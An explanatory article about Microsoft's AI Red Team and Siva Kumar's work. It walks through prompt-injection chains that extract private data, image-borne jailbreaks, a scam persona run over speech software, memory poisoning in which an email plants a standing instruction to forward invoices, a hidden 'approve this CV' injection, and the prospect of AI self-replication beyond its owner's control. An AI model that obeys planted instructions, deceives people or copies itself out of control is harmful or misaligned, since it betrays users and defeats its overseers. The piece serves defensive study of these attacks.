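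Attackers can exploit a model's ability to follow instructions. When the team tested Phi-3, a family of small Microsoft models, the larger versions followed instructions better, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest may make them easier to jailbreak. Siva Kumar is less cautious in SC Media, where he writes that smaller models are "typically safer". Resistance to jailbreaks is only one part of safety, and a small model that ignores malicious instructions may also ignore sensible ones.

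For the second lesson, the paper describes an attack that combined several simple steps. The testers used prompt injections in a language that is rare in training data to find out which internal functions a system had. They then used another injection to make it write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A tester who looked only at the model's answers could have missed how much the steps achieved together. The accompanying case study covers the model that refused typed requests for forbidden content but often complied when the request appeared on an image.

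The third lesson is about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They make it easy to compare models but can only measure harms that their designers thought of. The team's example of a newer harm is persuasion. In the second case study, testers got a language model to accept the role of a scammer, gave it information about persuasion tactics and connected it to speech software so it could hold a spoken conversation. They showed that someone could automate a phone scam from beginning to end with easy-to-obtain tools. They did not measure how many people would fall for it, so the test doesn't show how it compares with a human scammer.

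In the case study for the sixth lesson, which involved no attacker, testers asked an image generator for scenes of people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without saying whether anyone was a man or a woman. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures are enough to reveal a strong bias but not a slight one. If the generator drew male and female secretaries equally often, 50 pictures would usually show between 18 and 32 female secretaries by chance.

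Even with a clear count, the team still has to judge how serious the problem is. Engineers can usually find the cause of a security flaw and reproduce its effect. When a model gives a harmful answer, though, the team often can't say why, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore want detailed written policies for judging such output.

The seventh lesson covers old and new security risks. In one example of an old risk, outside researchers found they could reconstruct a chatbot's encrypted replies from the lengths of the pieces it sent them in. The weakness was in how the service transmitted the text, so changing the model would not have fixed it. The main new risk is prompt injection through documents and emails, because language models have trouble distinguishing text they should read from instructions they should follow. Bullwinkel and colleagues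 advise developers to assume that a model that receives untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information it has. Developers who follow this advice have to limit what a model can access, since they can't rely on training to make it resist prompt injection.

### The people on the team

Siva Kumar told CSO Online that his team now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. Each can judge answers that a security engineer probably couldn't. His example of a dangerous answer is a recipe for spreading botulinum toxin through the air, and it takes an expert to tell whether such a recipe would work. The linguist is most clearly useful for answers in languages other than English. According to SC Media, the team's members speak 17 languages in total.

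The third case study shows why a psychologist might help. Testers played users in distress, including people who were grieving or who spoke of harming themselves, and watched how a chatbot replied over a long conversation. They were looking for what Siva Kumar calls *psychosocial harm*, since a reply can contain no forbidden words and still make a desperate person feel worse. He admits in SC Media that the technology industry handles security failures better than these harms. According to the paper, Microsoft was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing them.

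Siva Kumar argued for bringing in outsiders, writing in July 2026 that no single internal team could fully replicate all the expertise and regional knowledge it needed.

### Tools before principles

"We can no longer talk about high-level principles," he told CRN when speaking about companies that manage security for other businesses. "Show me tools. Show me frameworks." He said a tester hired by such a company needs software, worked examples and a set of prompts to start from.

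His team has released two such tools for free. Counterfit, which Microsoft dates to 2020 and CRN to 2021, automated attacks on the older kind of machine-learning system. PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, followed in 2024 for generative AI. A tester gives PyRIT a goal and a set of prompts. The program can rewrite the prompts in different forms, send them to the system, use another language model to continue the conversation, and score the replies. It can also repeat an attack many times, which helps testers estimate how often the system fails.

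The scores are useful only if the scorer is right, which connects the fourth lesson to the fifth. Siva Kumar writes in SC Media that only people can decide whether an answer makes them uncomfortable or shows bias. A program can record and imitate these judgements only after a person has made them.

Automated attacks have since become more capable. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes a system that sends a prompt, reads the reply and keeps adjusting its attack until it succeeds. OpenAI trained it by *self-play*, in which AI systems improve by competing against each other. GPT-Red looks for prompt injections, where success is often easy to check because the model either followed the planted instruction or didn't. It weakens the case for looking for prompt injections by hand, but it doesn't show that a program can judge how well a chatbot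 has comforted a grieving person.

### What the 2025 talks added

His keynote at BlueHat India, which Microsoft's *Conference Agenda* lists for 15 May 2025, covered psychosocial harm, persuasion and a newer subject, *memory poisoning* in AI agents. Agents are AI systems that can act for their users, for example by sending emails, and many keep notes between conversations. Microsoft defines memory poisoning as planting false facts or unauthorised instructions in those notes, which the agent then treats as its user's own wishes.

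An agent might read an email that tells it to remember to copy all invoices to a certain address. If the agent saves that instruction, it may follow it weeks later, after the user has deleted the email. This attack can persist beyond the single conversation in which an ordinary prompt injection may do its damage. It should still be easier to repair than the data poisoning he discussed in earlier talks, because once the owner notices the bad instruction, she can delete it from the agent's stored notes without building a new model.

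A month before the keynote, Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced a list of such failures, to which Siva Kumar contributed. It included a case study in which an attacker corrupts an agent's memory and uses it to steal data. Microsoft suggested requiring outside approval for every change to the memory, limiting which parts of the system can reach it, and restricting the form of what the agent stores. However, a user who must approve every change may start approving them without reading. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that its red team often corrupted agents' memory during a year of tests on deployed agents.

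The abstract of his December 2025 talk at Black Hat MEA also lists "frontier harms such as persuasion and self-replication". Self-replication would mean that an AI system copies itself to another computer and runs there, perhaps beyond its owner's control. According to the abstract, the talk would teach the audience how to probe for these harms effectively. Eleven months earlier, Bullwinkel and colleagues had listed how to test for persuasion, deception and replication among the field's open questions. The team's scam experiment was a starting point for testing persuasion, but none of the paper's five case studies tested whether a model could copy itself.

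## How much red teaming can achieve and who should do it

At the RSA Conference in June 2022, Siva Kumar moderated a panel on whether AI red teaming was a fad or the future. The panelists were Anderson, Christina Liaghati of MITRE, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking other people's defences. Companies took up the practice quickly. By October 2023, the abstract for Siva Kumar's seminar at Stanford HAI listed AI red teams at Microsoft, Google, Meta and NVIDIA. But critics say red teaming has spread without making anything safer.

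### Raising the cost of an attack

Bullwinkel, Siva Kumar and their colleagues call it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to "solve" AI safety. They cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training the model to refuse makes that prompt harder to find but does not eliminate it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth, through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which they call *break-fix cycles*, and through laws that demand good security practice and punish attackers. If each attempt costs an attacker one cent and works one time in a hundred, each success will cost her a dollar on average. If defenders cut the success rate to one in 100,000, each success will cost her $1,000, which is too much for a $50 gift card but cheap for a company's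 customer records.

They predict that prompt injection will eventually be like the buffer overflow, a software flaw that was notorious in the early 2000s and that, in their view, defenders have largely contained but not eliminated.

### What happened to buffer overflows

A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for data, such as 64 characters for a name. If the program doesn't check the length, an attacker can enter 200 characters, and the surplus overwrites whatever lies next in memory. That may include the address of the instruction the program will run next. By choosing the surplus carefully, the attacker can make the program run code that she typed in as part of the name.

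*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) dates the discovery of this flaw to the 1970s and estimates that containing it took roughly three decades and several layers of defence.

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Bounds checking | The program checks that the input fits the buffer |
| Stack canaries (1998) | The program puts a known value beside the address and stops if that value changes |
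| Address randomisation | The system moves code and data around, so the attacker can't tell where to point |
| No-execute memory (2003) | The processor refuses to run anything stored in areas reserved for data |
| Memory-safe languages | The programming language prevents writing past the end of a buffer |

Even now, "largely mitigated" is a generous description of buffer overflows. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the FBI warned in their February 2025 *Secure by Design Alert* that attackers still use them to break into software. The agencies complained that many manufacturers still used unsafe methods even though effective defences existed, as Livesay (2025) reports in *CISA, FBI publish secure by design alert on memory safety*.

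MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks writing outside a buffer fifth, down from second a year earlier. It links that weakness to 12 flaws that attackers are known to have used, more than any of the four weaknesses ranked above it. If prompt injection follows the same course, companies can expect decades of work and continuing break-ins.

### Whether prompt injection can be contained

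The comparison may still be too hopeful, because engineers had a way to contain buffer overflows that they lack for prompt injection. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Computers process code and data differently, so engineers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides "approve this CV" in a CV, the model has no built-in way to distinguish the applicant's words from the recruiter's. He thinks developers may never fully prevent such attacks.

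Pant and colleagues proved a version of this limit for models that turn trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same kind of internal numbers. How well a detector can use those numbers to tell the two apart depends on the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 when the two look identical inside the model and 1 when they never overlap. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible detector would be wrong 1% of the time.

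A word gets the same numbers at the model's input no matter who wrote it, so TV must be below 1 there. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains deeper inside the model, where context has changed the numbers. Their proof rules out a perfect guarantee, but it doesn't show how often attacks will succeed.

They also think the buffer overflow is a good comparison. Early computers kept code and data in the same memory with nothing to separate them, and hardware makers added a separation later. Something similar might be possible for language models, and the proof does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats that separation as an open research problem and qualifies it with "if attainable".

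For now, defences that rely on the model itself do badly against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) covers two such defences. Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique, marks off trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. An automated attack that learned from its failures succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human testers found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

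Bullwinkel and colleagues said better defences would likely include *instruction hierarchies*, which train a model to rank its developer's instructions above other text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that existing attacks still succeeded 68% of the time against this defence on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

The same paper cites more encouraging figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken. In tests on coding agents, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a hundred attempts would have worked more than 99% of the time, so some targets were evidently much harder to break than others. These results are progress by Siva Kumar's measure, although an automated attacker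 can easily make a hundred attempts.

Ordinary software outside the model has done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter that checked each reply before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This was a favourable test for a filter, because finding a known password is far easier than recognising a harmful email that looks routine.

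David C therefore advises developers to limit what a fooled model can do. He likes the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not open the company's files, even if the email fooled it. It would also be less useful, since people want assistants that can read an email and act on it.

Siva Kumar's prediction is plausible if "contained" means that a successful injection does little damage. His team already tells developers to assume that a model reading untrusted text may produce anything. The evidence gives much less reason to expect models to learn to reliably ignore planted instructions.

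### What the critics say

Sven Cattell called his talk at RSA in 2025 "Most AI Red Teaming is Useless". He makes his case at greater length in the *Hackers' Almanack*, which DEF CON published that February with the University of Chicago. He argues that the public can't properly red-team a model when its documentation doesn't make clear what it should and shouldn't do, and that no small team, including one at Microsoft, can think of every way people will use it. He would adapt the disclosure programmes of ordinary software security, in which companies invite reports from anyone and often pay for good ones.

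Cattell wants to make any break "expensive and short lived", which is close to Siva Kumar's aim. They disagree more about where to start. Siva Kumar's team works backwards from the harms it fears, while Cattell would begin with the uses and limits people want for a model. Cattell's approach gives outsiders a clearer standard for what counts as a flaw, but it could miss a harm that nobody thought to forbid. His complaint about documentation applies less to Microsoft's own testers, who can ask the engineers what a product is for.

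The *Almanack* also objects, more bluntly, that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". Bullwinkel and colleagues partly answer this with break-fix cycles, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. But they also explain that the AI Red Team only finds risks, which product teams then have to fix. Of the paper's five case studies, only the one about the outdated video software ends with a repair. Readers can't tell from the paper how often the team's findings lead to safer products.

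Fixes can also create new risks, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged. They suggested *purple teaming*, in which testers repeatedly alternate between attacking and defending a system, as a possible improvement on a single round. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more prompt injections made AI agents easier to hijack, and warns that many successful attacks may be the same attack repeated.

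Two other RSA sessions had similarly discouraging titles. The secure-coding trainer Tanya Janca presented "50 Years of Failure" in 2025, and the 2026 conference included "Beyond Red Teaming". Conference sessions often leave little more than a title and an abstract, so Cattell's written argument is a better guide to the criticism. Siva Kumar could accept the title "Beyond Red Teaming", since his team also calls for regulation and secure design.

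For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) examined recent cases and surveyed the research literature. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but they think presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They offer a bank of questions to guide future tests.

Siva Kumar's team makes no such claim for red teaming, and acknowledges in its paper "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts. The team also lists as an open question how companies should standardise their methods so that they can communicate findings clearly. Until companies do so, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a test was thorough or just for show.

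### Opening the work to outsiders

In October 2023, Siva Kumar said he was pleased that anyone with a browser could look for failures in a language model. In a public trial that August, visitors to DEF CON had spent three days attacking eight chatbots. KQED reported more than 2,000 participants, while the abstract for Siva Kumar's Stanford seminar gives a figure of more than 2,500. *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, by the organisers Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that supplied models. The White House and the European Union sent observers.

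A big crowd can find many failures without showing how common any of them is. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that a single bad answer can show testers where to look, but a developer can dismiss it as a fluke. The organisers of this 2024 follow-up asked participants for enough examples to demonstrate a pattern. Nearly 500 people took part, and 48 of them shared $7,850 in rewards. The top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event, which supports Siva Kumar's view that newcomers can contribute.

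In July 2026 Siva Kumar announced his own, more selective programme for outsiders, the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Through it, Microsoft's AI Red Team has funded 18 university labs on six continents. Some study how people can attack or misuse AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders. Microsoft is also using EXTRA to build a network of specialists who will join its red teaming where it lacks expertise, for instance in a particular language or type of attack.

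The gifts are small by the standards of AI research. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the University of Washington received $25,000. If every lab received the same amount, the total would be $450,000, but Siva Kumar gives no figures in his post.

He reports no findings from EXTRA either, as expected in a launch announcement. He says the gifts are unrestricted so that Microsoft does not steer research towards its products. That should leave the labs free to choose what they study and publish the results, although a lab that hopes for another gift may hesitate to embarrass Microsoft. He does not say which models the labs or specialists may examine, whether the specialists may publish what they find, or how long Microsoft could ask them to delay publication.

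The rules for the 2024 DEF CON exercise were clearer. The model's developer accepted or rejected each report, but independent experts helped to settle disputes and the organisers promised to publish all the data shortly afterwards, so the developer could not hide a finding by rejecting it.

Siva Kumar himself makes a good case for independent testers, writing in the EXTRA post that independent security researchers routinely find risks "that vendors alone would not find". Microsoft's own testers have advantages, including access to engineers and unreleased products, but their employer also decides when to release a product and what to say about its flaws. Specialists who join Microsoft's tests would bring new knowledge but might not gain any say over those decisions.

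Government testers are another option, since they do not depend on a developer for funding. Microsoft announced partnerships with the American and British governments' AI testing bodies in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). The American partnership includes developing shared methods and datasets for testing how AI systems fail. Shared methods would help outsiders compare results, but Microsoft is helping to write tests that its own products may later have to pass.

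Researchers who test a company's AI without an invitation are the most independent, and they face the legal risks that Siva Kumar wrote about in 2020. In his post, he praises the disclosure programmes that give them a way to report ordinary software flaws, but EXTRA, as he describes it, offers them no new legal protection.
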